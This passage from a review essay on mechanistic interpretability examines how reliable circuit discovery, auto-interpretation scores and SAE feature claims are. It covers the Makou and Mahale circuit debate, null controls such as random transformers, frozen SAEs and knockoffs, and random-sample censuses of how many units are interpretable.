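The main reply to results like Mahale's is that circuits with different edges may carry out the same computation. If a model has redundant routes to an answer, a discovery program has to keep some and drop others, and small differences in the data can change which ones it keeps.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a copying task. The model reads five random words, a sixth word and ten distractors, then sees the first five again and has to produce the sixth. The team used words from four frequency ranges, from rare to common, plus a mixture weighted by frequency, and extracted three circuits for each condition in five Pythia models, 75 in total. In the largest model, circuits from different samples of the same frequency range shared only 39% of their edges, about the same as the 37% shared by circuits from different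 ranges. The low overlap between ranges is therefore little evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

Several tests found that these differences hardly affected what the circuits do:

- A circuit extracted from one sample of words was about as accurate on other samples from the same range, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.02.
- Makou and colleagues took the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. This improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81–97% as much as on the edges' own condition.
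- The edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in the four larger models.
- When the team replaced activations from a prompt in one frequency range with those from a prompt in another, the four larger models gave the second prompt's answer at least 94% of the time.

They also checked that their method could detect different mechanisms where these exist. They trained small networks to either copy a word from the prompt or look up the answer in a memorised table, depending on a cue. Switching off groups of components confirmed that six of the networks used separate parts for the two rules. In these networks, edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

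Mahale anticipated the reply and compared which examples each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples, on average. But circuits with unrelated mistakes would also agree fairly often, so Mahale used Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.603 - 0.597}{1 - 0.597} \approx 0.015$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

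This answer is weaker than it looks, because many of the circuits barely work. The smallest third got about half the examples right, roughly what guessing between the two names would achieve. Two circuits that both miss the mechanism will make unrelated mistakes. Makou and colleagues, by contrast, found circuits that kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy in the four larger models. They used a different discovery program, having found that one from the family Mahale used recovered only 2–15% of accuracy at the same circuit size. Mahale's flip rate may therefore partly reflect how poor some of the tools are. But kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, including those where accuracy reached 95%.

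On the other side, the agreement rates that Makou and colleagues report are also weak evidence. Pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples in the larger models, but their average accuracy was 88–96%, and circuits that accurate would agree on 79–92% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. The transfer tests and the comparison of shared edges are much better evidence, and Mahale did neither. But Makou and colleagues mainly changed the words in the prompts and studied only two simple tasks in one family of models, so their results don't show that circuits from very different analysis settings would also be interchangeable. Running their transfer tests on Mahale's most accurate circuits would test this directly.

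Even if all these circuits reflect one mechanism, "early layers" and "late layers" are contradictory descriptions of it. Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit at least three times and keeping only the edges found in most of the extractions. *CIRCUS* (2026) extends this approach to the analyst's settings. It counts how often each edge appears across a set of configurations and sorts the edges into core, contingent and noise. The counts depend on which configurations the researcher includes. The tests so far cover short factual prompts in models with one to two billion parameters.

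### Scores that depend on the draw

The same question applies to auto-interpretation scores for single latents. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied four parts of the scoring procedure: the corpus, the random draw of passages from it, the language model that writes the description, and the wording of the description. For each part, they calculated the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 means changing that part makes no difference to a latent's score, and they treat anything below 0.5 as poor. The table shows their results for Pythia-160M on detection and fuzzing, described earlier, and on simulation, the original method of predicting activation token by token.

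| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Results for a larger model, Apertus-8B, were broadly similar. A low value for the corpus can be legitimate, because a latent for programming terms should score differently on Wikipedia and on computer code. That reason doesn't justify a low value for the draw of passages. With simulation and detection scoring, the ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict, or less. A showcase latent picked for its high score may therefore owe that score to the passages that happened to be drawn.

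Averages were more stable. The mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora, so a claim about the typical latent is safer than a claim about a particular one, at least with this score.

A low value in the table can mean either that the scores are very noisy or that the latents have similar true scores. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15, the reliability is $0.05^2/(0.05^2+0.15^2) = 0.10$. Averaging each latent's score over ten independent draws would raise the reliability to 0.53. This may be why the 49 latents in Chen's study kept much the same ranking on new text while the latents in the new study did not. The new study also used only 100–267 latents per condition, one scoring model and one layer of each model.

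Differences between SAE architectures explained at most 11% of the variation in any score, less than the four procedural choices combined. If two papers report different scores for two kinds of SAE, readers can't tell whether the better score comes from the SAE or from the passages.

### Honest disagreement and picking the best result

Results could vary this much even if each researcher ran only one analysis and reported whatever came out. Averaging many such studies would bring readers closer to the typical result. But when researchers choose the specification that looks best, they bias every study in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove the error.

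Mahale's counts show how easily a researcher could find a result to support a favoured answer. Only 8.5% of the specifications that produced a claim attributed the task to the middle layers. A researcher who favoured that answer and tried ten of these specifications at random would find at least one that supported it 59% of the time, and readers couldn't tell from the published circuit that it had been selected. But a script ran all the specifications and Mahale reported them together, so the study can't show that anyone picks results in this way. The same is true of the two studies by Méloux and colleagues.

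Some choices shift results in a predictable direction, which makes them more tempting. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the mean simulation score on Pythia ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the corpus, so a team that tried all four corpora and reported the best score could gain up to 0.14 without improving its SAE. Makou and colleagues found a larger effect in circuit testing. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including connections that the discovery program rejected. For the edges common to all conditions, this lenient test raised accuracy by between 22 and 85 percentage points. Because the test is standard practice, researchers may not realize that it favors their results.

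We can learn more about researchers from the projects with many teams. The 70 brain-imaging teams had fixed hypotheses, and their answers counted whether or not they found an effect, so they had less reason than usual to hunt for one, but they still disagreed. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* reports a similar project in social science, in which a quarter of the estimates from 71 teams were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive and the rest were not significant. Neither the researchers' competence nor their possible confirmation bias explained the spread. Large disagreements can evidently arise without anyone picking results, so disagreement between interpretability papers isn't evidence that anyone picked results.

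Better evidence would come from placing published analyses on a specification curve. If researchers choose their settings without regard to the outcome, published specifications should be spread along the curve. A cluster at the end with the most favorable results would suggest selection. Preregistration prevents such selection in a single study by fixing the specification before the results are known. Mahale also drafted two abstracts before the main run, one for each outcome.

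## Do the same methods find clean features where there are none?

Preregistration stops researchers from picking the best of many analyses, but even an analysis fixed in advance can find structure that isn't there. Researchers can check for this with a null control, which means running the same analysis on something that lacks the structure by construction.

### The dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest, using a commonly used threshold of p < 0.001 and a minimum cluster size of three voxels. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significant, including a cluster in the salmon's brain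 cavity. After the researchers corrected for the number of voxels tested, none was significant, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25.

About eight of 8,064 voxels should pass p < 0.001 by chance alone. Finding sixteen is not surprising, because neighbouring voxels share noise, so false positives come in clumps.

In a later journal version, Bennett and colleagues reported that 193 of 260 relevant papers published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 (74%) had corrected for multiple comparisons. They also warned that correction does not fix circular analysis. According to *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), correction can push meaningful effects below the threshold.

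### An untrained network that seems to detect sentiment

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged each layer's activations over each sentence. They tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with whether the review was positive, and several correlations were significant at p < 0.05. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a concept from a layer's activations, and it identified the sentiment of new sentences more accurately than chance.

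With so many tests, some correlations will pass p < 0.05 by luck, as some of the salmon's voxels did. The researchers chose not to correct for multiple comparisons, and they don't expect these weak correlations to remain significant after such a correction.

Correction does not remove the probe's result, because the result isn't due to chance. Reviews contain words such as "wonderful" and "dull". A random network scrambles the representations of these words but leaves them different from one another, so a probe can learn that the scrambled version of "wonderful" goes with positive reviews, and this rule will work on new sentences too. The result doesn't show that the network had learned about sentiment, because the information was already in the text.

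To rule this out, the paper proposes comparing the trained network with random networks of the same design, not with guessing. The researcher randomises the weights $B$ times, repeats the whole analysis on each random network, and counts how many of the resulting scores $T_b$ equal or exceed the trained network's score $T_{\text{obs}}$:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

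If three of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, then $p = 4/101 \approx 0.04$. Twenty random networks are enough to reach significance at the 0.05 level, since the smallest possible p-value is then $1/21 \approx 0.048$.

The paper applies this test to three concepts, with 100 random networks each time. For sentiment, probes on every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better. For the third concept, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of the language model Pythia-160m. They randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random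 layers reduced this to about 38%, while passing them through the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model was clearly better than the random networks.

The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Individual words largely reveal whether a review is positive, so a trained network has little room to do better. The paper suggests that a task whose answer can't be inferred from individual tokens would be a useful contrast.

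### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They took Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and compared each with four altered versions:

- the model as it was before training began;
- a version with every weight replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights;
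- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept;
- a control with all its trained weights, which received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word looked different every time it occurred.

They trained SAEs on each version, with 64 latents per activation dimension and 32 latents active on each token. They then sampled 100 latents from each SAE, had a language model describe them, and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise control stayed near chance. The random versions scored relatively badly in the smallest models. That fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose auto-interpretation scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

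In a random version of the largest model, one latent fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Others fire on "papers", "trainers" or "small". These latents are easy to describe, which helps explain the high scores, although the language model described the "Stark" latent as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. In the trained model, a latent in layer 8 fires on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

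Heap and colleagues measured this difference by calculating how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Average entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if latents there represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in random models. The noise control also had high entropy, so high entropy alone doesn't show that a latent represents an abstract concept. Only the trained model had latents with both high entropy and high auto-interpretation scores, meaning that they fired on a variety of tokens and still fitted a description.

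Trained SAEs therefore pass a control that the average score misses. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not prove an SAE has found computations the model learned. They explicitly do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models. Their paper's original title was about SAEs interpreting random transformers, and they changed it to one about the metrics' shortcomings.

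### Where the structure in a random network comes from

One explanation is that the input already has the structure SAEs look for. Suppose a token's embedding $\mathbf{x}$ is a sum of a few concept directions, plus noise. If the columns of $\mathbf{D}$ are the directions and $\mathbf{z}$ holds their mostly zero strengths, then multiplying by a random weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$ gives

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{W}\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

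The directions have changed, but the same few concepts are active with the same strengths, so an SAE can still find those concepts. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random networks and found that these steps may add sparse structure, even when the input is plain noise. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

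The first explanation would also account for why random networks did badly in chess. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers found SAEs extract far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. A random network can pass on the rare word that often comes with a concept in text, but it is unlikely to detect a knight fork, which depends on the relative positions of several pieces.

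Some of the similarity may come from the scoring method. According to a second-hand report in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought the auto-interpretation pipeline partly explained them. Chen's work on fuzzing makes this plausible, since the highlighting in stored test passages revealed most of the answers. But the noise control used the same scoring method and stayed near chance. If the scoring model had been relying on the highlights, the control should have scored well too.

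The score does differ between some models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model that allows only a few of its neurons to fire at once. On 100 randomly sampled neurons, the model scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well and 0.5 for guessing. Both models were trained, so the comparison doesn't measure how much of the score depends on learning.

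### Freezing parts of the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and sabotaged the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent fires and how strongly, and a decoder, which holds the latents' directions. Normally training adjusts both. Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with three handicapped versions:

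- In the frozen decoder, every latent keeps a random direction throughout training.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, directions can move, but only while their cosine similarity to the random starting point stays at 0.8 or higher.
- In the frozen encoder, the pattern of inputs that excites each latent is random, and training can change only the threshold at which the latent fires and its direction in the decoder.

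Their main experiments used Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. The table shows one SAE design, with about 160 latents active on each token. Concept detection measures how accurately the single best latent can, for example, tell positive reviews from negative ones, where guessing gives 0.5. For the fact-editing score, the researchers swap some latents' values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then say that Paris is in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving the others alone.

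| SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection | Fact editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.87 on auto-interpretation (0.88 in the main text), and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs and that the usual metrics are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

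The results support the second half of this conclusion better than the first. The abstract compares the trained SAE with whichever of the three baselines scored best on each metric, which is itself a small selection effect. The baseline score of 0.69 for concept detection comes from the frozen decoder, and the 0.73 for fact editing comes from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline did as well as the trained SAE on every metric.

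"Soft-frozen" also allows more learning than it seems to. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point $\mathbf{d}_0$ can be written as

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{d}_0 + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction at right angles to $\mathbf{d}_0$. A latent can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any feature. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where the similarity between two random directions is typically only about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of coming within 0.8 of a given feature. That is correct, but partial alignment may be enough to do well on these metrics. They did try tighter limits. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, fact editing fell only to 0.68 and concept detection to 0.64, so partial alignment may not be the whole story.

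The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for auto-interpretation, because that score depends on when a latent fires, and both decoder baselines still have fully trained encoders. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the sampled latents scored above 0.7, which is clearly worse than a trained SAE, whose latents averaged 0.90. But if the same share holds across all 73,728 latents, about 22,000 would score above 0.7, so a researcher looking for good examples would find plenty even in a dictionary whose latents respond to random patterns.

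Size also helps explain why frozen SAEs can detect concepts. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will happen to lie close to the direction that separates positive from negative reviews. Testing the best match on new text wouldn't reveal that it was accidental, because the direction would still line up with the concept.

The fact-editing results are harder to interpret outside the main layer. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it preserves all the other facts but fails to change the intended one. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and the baselines between 0.48 and 0.52. One of the Llama baselines explained none of the variance and detected concepts no better than chance, but still scored 0.485. The baselines probably match trained SAEs in these cases because the edits hardly work with either.

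The three layers, two SAE designs and five baseline variants gave 30 comparisons for each metric. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for concept detection and 20 for fact editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per SAE, so a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs perform equally well. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

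### A test with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so a high score can't be checked against them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active in each sample. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and the correct number active per sample, then measured how close each true feature was to its nearest latent.

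When every feature was equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them matched 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the task was solvable. The other three had found different directions that combine to give much the same activations.

In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

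Low recovery of features is compatible with decent coverage of what happens in the data. Feature frequencies in this test ranged over 4.3 powers of ten, evenly on a logarithmic scale. If an SAE recovers only the most frequent share $q$ of the features, those features account for about

$$1 - 10^{-4.3q}$$

of all feature occurrences. For $q = 0.08$ this is 55%, and for TopK's 43% it is 99%. Someone who wants to describe typical activations might be satisfied with TopK, but someone looking for a rare feature would probably not find it.

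TopK's advantage may not carry over to language models. On Gemma, the gap between frozen and trained SAEs was about the same for TopK as for the other designs. The artificial features were also independent, unlike concepts in text. However, on a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true features, while the other designs explained much of the variance without matching those features well.

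### Knockoffs and the false discovery rate

A researcher may want to know which latents are related to a particular label, such as positive sentiment, without a long list of accidental matches. Knockoffs are synthetic decoys that make it possible to control the false discovery rate in such a search. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied them to an SAE for Pythia-70M in the following steps:

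1. Create a decoy for each latent that has the same pattern of correlations with the other latents, without using the labels. The decoy therefore contains no information about the label beyond what the real latents supply.
2. Train one classifier to predict the label from all the latents and all the decoys together.
3. For each latent $j$, subtract the size of the decoy's weight from the size of the latent's weight: $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$.
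4. Keep the latents whose $W_j$ is above a threshold $t$.

A latent that adds nothing to the prediction should beat its decoy as often as it loses. The number of latents that lose by at least $t$ is therefore an estimate of how many useless latents win by at least $t$. To hold the false discovery rate to 10%, the method picks the lowest threshold at which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

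Enkhbayar started with 32,768 latents, kept the 512 with the highest average activation, and tested them on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The method selected 129 of them. The formula implies that at most 11 latents scored below their decoys by the same margin, since $(1+11)/129 = 0.093$ and one more would have exceeded the limit of 0.1. On average, no more than a tenth of the latents this method selects should be false discoveries.

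This guarantee depends on making the decoys correctly. Enkhbayar generated them as if latent activations followed a bell curve, but SAE latents are usually zero and only occasionally active. The paper doesn't show how well the guarantee holds for such data.

The results don't support Enkhbayar's further conclusion that about 25% of the latents carry real signal and 75% are noise or spurious correlations. A latent for Arabic script would be a real feature even though it would be useless for predicting the sentiment of English film reviews. The method tests what each latent adds to the rest, so it can also miss a latent that tracks sentiment well if others carry the same information. Cavus and colleagues found many such near-duplicates among hallucination neurons. The 25% also applies only to the 512 most active latents, which are less than 2% of the dictionary.

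Most importantly, knockoffs can't show that a latent cleanly matches its description, because they only test whether the latent helps predict a label. Suppose a researcher names a latent "praise for actors" when it actually fires on exclamation marks. If enthusiastic reviewers use more exclamation marks, the latent can pass the test with the wrong name. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the method doesn't explain what latents represent or show that they are causally important.

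*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) takes a simpler approach to the same problem. It tests whether a neuron is linked to one concept more strongly than it would be if neurons and concepts were interchangeable, and applies a Bonferroni correction. Neither method replaces a comparison with a random network. The probe on untrained BERT found a real association between activations and sentiment, so a knockoff test on the same network could correctly select units that predict sentiment, even though the network had learned nothing.

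### What a null control can establish

The explanations a control can rule out depend on what it leaves intact. Comparing a trained network with a random one isolates the effect of training, because both receive real text. A frozen SAE still receives activations from a trained model, so this control tests only what the SAE learned.

| Control | What it leaves intact | What a better score than the control supports |
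|---|---|---|
| All model weights random | The text and the network's design | Training the model made a difference |
| Layers random, embeddings trained | What the model learned about individual tokens | The trained layers add something |
| Noise in place of embeddings | The trained weights | The score depends on consistent input |
| Part of the SAE frozen | The trained model | Training that part of the SAE made a difference |
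| Shuffled labels or knockoffs | The activations | The unit is associated with the label |

A high score on a control reduces how much a researcher can learn from a high score on the real model. Suppose half of a model's latents reflect something it learned, and 90% of those get a high score. If 10% of the other latents also get a high score, then a high score raises the probability that a latent reflects something learned from 50% to $0.9/(0.9+0.1) = 90\%$. If 85% of the others do, the probability rises only to $0.9/(0.9+0.85) \approx 51\%$. The high scores in random transformers therefore weaken the evidence that a trained model's latents are meaningful, but they don't show that those latents are meaningless.

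The latents in a random network aren't necessarily mistakes either. One that fires on every "papers" and nothing else has perfect precision and recall for that word. It fails the third requirement for a clean match, causal role, because an untrained model's output has no sensible relation to the word. Tests of when a unit fires can't detect this failure, so causal tests are a better way to look for a difference between trained and random networks. A causal test also has to target the individual unit. The fact-editing test learns which latents to swap and may swap many at once, so it can succeed even if no individual latent has the meaning its name suggests.

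Subtracting the control's score from the trained model's score also doesn't give the share of structure that the model learned. If trained and random models both score 0.85, the difference is zero, even though the trained model's SAE may have latents for economic development and the random model's only latents for single words. Heap and colleagues found such a difference only because they measured something other than the score.

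None of these controls takes much compute. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE in about 12 hours on one GPU, so training all three frozen versions would take about 36 hours. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that some controls on the model itself, such as randomly rotating one layer's activations, take no more than a single run of the model.

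## How many units are interpretable when they are sampled at random?

Published estimates of the share of units that are interpretable range from under 2% to 100%. Most come from censuses, studies that rate every unit in a defined population, or a random sample of it, and include the failures in the total. Much of the variation comes from differences in what researchers counted as a success, which units they left out, and who did the rating, so an average would mean very little.

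### Counts from 2023 and 2024

Bills and colleagues described and scored about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Cammarata, who started that project at OpenAI, writes that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. Only about 0.6% reached the score of 0.8 that Huang and colleagues required for their sample. Each score depends on both the neuron and its description, so an interpretable neuron would score low if GPT-4 described it poorly.

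In the same year, Bricken and colleagues published blinded ratings, from 0 to 14, of neurons and latents in their small one-layer model. Cammarata reports that the median neuron got 0, which means the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. At least half the neurons therefore got 0, but we can't tell from the median how many of the others were clean. Bricken and colleagues argued that the typical latent, unlike the typical neuron, is interpretable.

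In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus described each one and then predicted its activations on held-out text, and its predictions were significantly better for the latents. The team also inspected 50 of each by hand and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. The paper sets no threshold for counting a unit in these samples as interpretable, so the results support a comparison between latents and neurons but don't show what share of either is interpretable. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a similar pilot with 100 latents and 100 neurons from an image model, in which an automated rater also preferred the latents.

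### A census of two kinds of dictionary

An ordinary SAE reconstructs the activations for one token at a time. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, suspected that this fills the dictionary with latents for wording and formatting. They trained an ordinary SAE on the open model Qwen3.5-9B-Base and compared it with one that reconstructs the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. They sampled 1,000 latents at random from the 65,536 in each dictionary.

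For each latent, a language model read ten strongly activating passages, each from a different held-out document, without being told which SAE the latent came from. A latent passed if one idea or function explained at least six of the ten passages and no surface rule was enough to explain them. Surface rules included particular words, fixed phrases, names and punctuation. The ordinary dictionary had 172 passing latents (17.2%), and the passage-level dictionary had 348 (34.8%).

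A latent that fires only on the word "papers" would fail this test, however reliably it fires. The 17.2% is therefore the share of latents with a meaning beyond wording, and the share that people could understand is probably higher. But the test is also lenient, because a latent can pass even if four of the ten passages that strongly activate it don't fit, and the test doesn't cover weak activations or passages that fit but don't activate the latent.

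Few censuses are reported as well as this one. The team kept every latent it drew in the denominator. Dropping the inactive latents would have made little difference, because these dictionaries had hardly any.

### A panel chosen after a null result

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a model that predicts the shapes of proteins from their chains of amino acids. A latent might fire on one kind of amino acid, or on the places where a protein binds zinc. Jedryszek and Crook ran Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test, also called the intruder test, by asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 to pick the one example in five that doesn't activate the latent. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

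Of 141 latents, 17 (12.1%) reached the pass mark of 50% accuracy. The researchers' released code also records whether accuracy on each latent was significantly better than guessing, a weaker test that 61 of the 141 passed (43.3%). A typical latent had 42 trials, so it needed 21 correct answers to reach the pass mark but only 14 to pass the weaker test. Luck alone would not explain the 61 passes, because about seven latents at most would pass the weaker test if the rater were guessing on all of them.

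The 141 latents all came from between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing frequency, so they are not a random sample of the dictionary. Jedryszek and Crook were testing whether latents that reappear when an SAE is retrained are easier to interpret. In their first comparison, they found no difference, because they used latents that fire often, almost none of which were clearly interpretable. They then chose the 20th to 60th percentile band because an earlier check had suggested the effect would be strongest there. They disclose all this in an appendix and warn readers about it. The choice of band mostly affects their result about retraining, but it probably raises the 12.1% too. If no latent outside the band could pass, the share for the whole dictionary would be about 5%.

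Most of the passing latents could have passed just because they favour a particular amino acid, whatever else they detect. A simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids was right slightly more often than Claude (36.3% against 34.3%), and 16 of the 17 passing latents also passed under that rule.

### Goodfire's audits

The highest shares for large language models come from Goodfire, where Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In the sets he examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures at strong activations, though he says these samples were relatively small. He calls the audits preliminary, and added a number partly because early reviewers of the essay felt lost without one.

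Goodfire is an interpretability company, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that models can be interpreted. In late November 2026, inneratom-ai announced an outside labelling study to test the 90% figure.

Tigges and colleagues used a different criterion on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron's activations and which later neurons used its output, then grouped similar traces into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with far more causal importance than the rest. A neuron can therefore count as tidy even if the texts that activate it look unrelated, as long as the model uses it in the same way each time.

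They also tested written descriptions of the neurons. Given a neuron's description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage when the alternatives were random text. It could also use the descriptions to write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. These written passages are useful evidence about recall, which most censuses don't measure, but the strongest passage a model can devise doesn't show how often an ordinary passage on the same subject would make the neuron fire.

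The study includes baselines made from random directions, which are needed to interpret any figure for the share of neurons that are interpretable. In BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons. A 90% pass rate for neurons would be much more notable if random directions passed the same test 30% of the time than if they passed it 85% of the time.

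### The shares side by side

The table collects the results that give a share or a bound on one, and adds two more samples. Paulo and Belrose had people take the intruder test on 56 latents from SmolLM2, a very small language model. *Sparse Transformer* reports a hand inspection of 20 random neurons from its sparsely firing model. Where a count is available, the last column gives a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a share estimated from a sample.

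| Model and units | How chosen | Rater | Pass mark | Share passing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | All, about 300,000 | Language model | Description predicts activations (most generous measure) | 1.7% | |
| One-layer model, neurons | Blinded ratings | Person | More than 0 points out of 14 | At most half | |
| SmolLM2, latents | About 14 from each of four layers | The researchers | Intruder found over 80% of the time | About a third | 23–47% |
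| Qwen3.5-9B, ordinary SAE latents | 1,000 at random, none dropped | Language model | Shared meaning beyond wording | 17.2% | 15–20% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, passage-level SAE latents | 1,000 at random, none dropped | Language model | Shared meaning beyond wording | 34.8% | 32–38% |
| Boltz-1, latents | 141 from one frequency band, saturated latents dropped | Language model | Intruder found at least 50% of the time | 12.1% | 8–18% |
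| Boltz-1, the same latents | As above | Language model | Intruder found more often than by guessing | 43.3% | 35–52% |
| Sparse Transformer, neurons | 20 at random | The researchers | One specific concept | 100% | 84–100% |
| Qwen3-32B, neuron poles | Preliminary audits | Goodfire | One main job | About 90% | |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, neurons | Goodfire's November study | Goodfire's tools | One mode, or one dominant mode | A majority | |

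The intervals account only for chance in which units were sampled, not for a biased rater, a different training run or a better rule. Individual scores are noisy as well. In the SmolLM2 study, people saw only 10 to 20 trials for most latents. With ten trials, a latent with a true recognition rate of 70% would score over 80% about one time in seven.

None of these criteria covers precision, recall and causal role together. For example, one of the Boltz-1 latents fires on the amino acid histidine when it is part of a short sequence called the HRD motif, and in proteins with that motif it fires on no other histidine. The latent passed the intruder test but detected only nine of the 23 HRD motifs in the data, a recall of 39%.

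There is less causal evidence. Wang and colleagues tried to steer the model with 1,000 latents per dictionary, but they tested each latent at five or more strengths and kept its best score. The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. They also report averages instead of the share of latents that worked.

### What counts as one concept

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria that researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning:

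- It fires on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description covers its behaviour.
- It plays one causal role in the model.
- Nobody can split it into smaller parts.

A unit can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Cammarata describes a neuron that activates strongly for the Titanic and weakly for other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. "The Titanic and related things" is a short description, so the neuron meets the third criterion. But if weak activations count, it is a poor detector of the Titanic. It might also fail the last criterion, since someone could treat the ship and steam engines as separate concepts.

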